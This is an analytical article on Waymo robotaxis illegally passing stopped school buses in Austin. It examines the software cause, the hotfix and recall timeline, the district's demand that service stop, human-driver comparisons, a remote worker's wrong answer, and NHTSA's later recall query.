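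That makes no sense with a school bus that is loading children, though it would be considerate towards a city bus trying to pull out. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the school bus will not move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals.

If Waymo's account is right, the behaviour was emergent, because it needed both the older feature and the new predictions. The fleet's history provides part of the test, since the courtesy feature did not produce the behaviour with the old predictions but did with the new ones. Waymo then changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. If that change alone had ended the violations, it would be strong evidence of an interaction. But the same release also made other changes to how cars behaved around school buses, and the violations continued.

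The behaviour was also a safety failure, because no camera can see a child hidden by the bus. Waymo's best counterargument is that the sensors and software for avoiding people still worked fully while a car was passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but the car can react only once the child is visible. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour, but less than one metre from 5 miles per hour. Only the slower car would stop in time for a child who steps out four metres ahead. A Waymo manager, Vishay Nihalani, conceded a related point to Good Morning America, saying that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules.

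"Unmodelled capability" fits less well. Driving past a stationary vehicle is an ordinary skill for a robotaxi, but the cars used it at the wrong time.

### The hotfix and the recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule |
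| 5 November | Installation begins; Waymo writes to the Austin district about its software updates |
| 17 November | Every affected car has the update |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop service at school times |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo has stopped service and whether it will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

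The decision on a hotfix came 38 days after the first known event, and updating the last car took another 18. Engineers spent some of that time finding the cause, which they did in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with their stop arms out. Installing the update in stages was reasonable, since a faulty update could have created a new problem across the whole fleet at once, but it left some cars on the old software for up to 12 more days.

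When the committee chose the hotfix, it also began analysing how dangerous the behaviour was by comparison. The Safety Board later considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

Waymo's recall filing put the company's explanation on the public record, with a date by which the problem was supposed to be over, so NHTSA could compare later incidents with that date. The filing changed nothing on the road, because every affected car already had the remedy. NHTSA may have influenced the decision to file. On 24 November the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would file a recall for the fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and the Safety Board made its decision eight days later. The published correspondence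 doesn't show whether the email was the reason.

### Austin's demand that service stop

Austin ISD's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. In one recording, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

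When Waymo announced the recall, it refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's police said the company disagreed with their assessment of the risk.

In November, the district concluded that Waymo's updates were not working. Its strongest evidence was that five violations had followed Waymo's letter of 5 November. However, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November. Waymo finished installing the updates three days later, so all five cars could still have had the old software. Waymo had the software version of each car, which would have settled the question.

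The argument for waiting became much weaker on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Every affected car had the update by then, so Waymo no longer had good reason to assume the problem was over, but it kept the service running at school times.

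The demand would have suspended Waymo's service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggested narrower restrictions that would have kept stopped school buses outside the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Cars could avoid scheduled bus stops at the relevant times, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Treating every stopped bus as loading would have made cars wait behind some parked buses, but that seems a minor drawback given that the cause was uncertain.

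Waymo responded differently to closed freeway lanes in May 2026, restricting freeway driving the day after seven cars entered them. Freeways are easier to exclude because they stay in one place, although school buses do follow published timetables. California's motor-vehicle department could also order the cars off the state's freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported, whereas Austin's school district could only make a request, which Waymo refused.

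### Whether human drivers do better

Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. Even if that is right, the figure covers all driving, and cars that rarely injure pedestrians can still be bad at waiting for school buses.

Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police compared the Waymos with human drivers. He said that about 98% of people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). But the 98% figure would be about as high if citations had no effect. Koopman estimates that roughly 1% of the area's human drivers had been caught, so if violations were spread at random and citations taught nobody anything, about 99% of the people with one citation would still have avoided another.

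Koopman also divided the 24 violations recorded by mid-January by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin. That is 12 violations per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for human drivers, and he called Waymo's performance "shockingly bad". But a robotaxi drives for much of the day and might easily meet ten times as many school buses as a private car, in which case the two would have about the same number of violations per bus they meet.

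The useful measure is violations per encounter with a school bus that has its signals on. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without that figure, nobody outside the company can say whether its cars did better or worse than human drivers.

Koopman's other objection, which does not depend on the numbers, is that a human driver who had passed dozens of stopped school buses could not avoid the citations by pointing to a good record with pedestrians.

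### Violations the recall did not explain

The recall covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then moved off. Koopman found that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* also describes cars that continued to accelerate past buses. A car that never begins to stop may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, in which case changing its priorities would not help.

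FOX Business reported that Austin's school police had cited Waymos 20 times by the start of December, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall. The others may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not yet have matched them to its records. The recall report refers to "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that cars had sometimes passed them before the August release.

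Waymo seems to have suspected a recognition problem as well. In December, after the recall decision, it collected data on the district's school buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised and responded to the buses' signals.

The count in Austin reached 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). If the five additional violations all happened after 17 November, they occurred in about five and a half weeks of term. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight on average in that time, but it would still have produced five or fewer about one time in six by chance. These figures are therefore weak evidence for the "material improvement" that Waymo was claiming.

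### The wrong answer from a remote worker

One of those violations had a cause that the recall report did not mention. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus coming the other way on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mainly from video.

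The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

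The car stopped, requested help and received a wrong answer. In the recall, by contrast, cars drove on because the software classed them as being in the way. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days after the preliminary report, goes too far, because the NTSB had not determined the probable cause and warned that its information might change.

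The answer was wrong, but investigators still have to find out why the worker gave it. The image may have been too small or out of date, or the lights may have been between flashes. Four drivers had already gone past by the time the worker replied, which might have made it look as though the signals were off. The worker may also have been overloaded. About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That ratio doesn't show that they are overworked, since a car may need help only occasionally. Logs of how many questions each worker was handling would be better evidence.

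Retraining the worker would also leave the design unchanged. The car had stopped, and one worker's answer was enough to make it move again. The mistaken "no" sent it past children who were boarding, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have caused a short wait. Because the consequences are so unequal, Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If they are looking at the same poor image, their errors will not be independent and the second worker will help much less.

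Almost six weeks earlier, in its December request, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria for deciding whether a car could proceed.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). It is also looking at an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Koopman says a final report will probably take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028 (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

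### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

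Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found in the filing that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. NHTSA does say that most of the incidents came after the fix, so if it counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 incidents must have followed the fix. The district had reported only five more by mid-January. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents missing from the district's count, or have left out some of the early ones.

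The fix could still have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it. Suppose there were 25 incidents in the nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix and 30 in the next 26 weeks of term. Most would have happened afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. To tell whether the cars improved, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses they encountered in each period.

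Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is better evidence than anything the company could offer in December 2025. About 20 weeks of term passed between the incident on 25 March and the query. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation would put the rate in Austin below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it had been, provided that the cars still encountered as many buses and the cameras still worked. But citations cover only what cameras and police catch, and the event of 22 September 2025, the first on Waymo's own list, did not lead to one.

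Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. The incidents after the fix may have happened mostly between November and March, and a later update may have reduced them. In that case, the recall remedy would have been inadequate even though the cars now behave much better.

| Subject | Established | Under investigation | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Cars passed buses with their signals on; Waymo blamed an interaction in its software | How many of the violations that interaction explains | Each car's software version, predictions and planned path |
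| 12 January 2026 | A worker answered "No" and the car drove on | The probable cause, including why the car had to ask | The image the worker saw, and the worker's other tasks at the time |
| After the fix | Most incidents NHTSA identified came later | Why they happened, and whether the remedy was adequate | Encounters with stopped buses before and after each update |

NHTSA had not announced a result by early December. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for a separate problem, which was that they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers says the company had fixed this with software before it filed the recall. The NTSB is also reviewing reports that Waymos in Austin drove past lowered railway crossing arms.

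Nobody has shown that these problems share a cause with the school bus incidents. In each case, though, a car that should have waited for a signal moved too early or didn't wait at all. Waymo's engineers could test for a common cause by replaying all three kinds of incident with the same software and checking which predictions and priorities made the car move. If they were the same each time, a remedy written only for school buses would have been too narrow.
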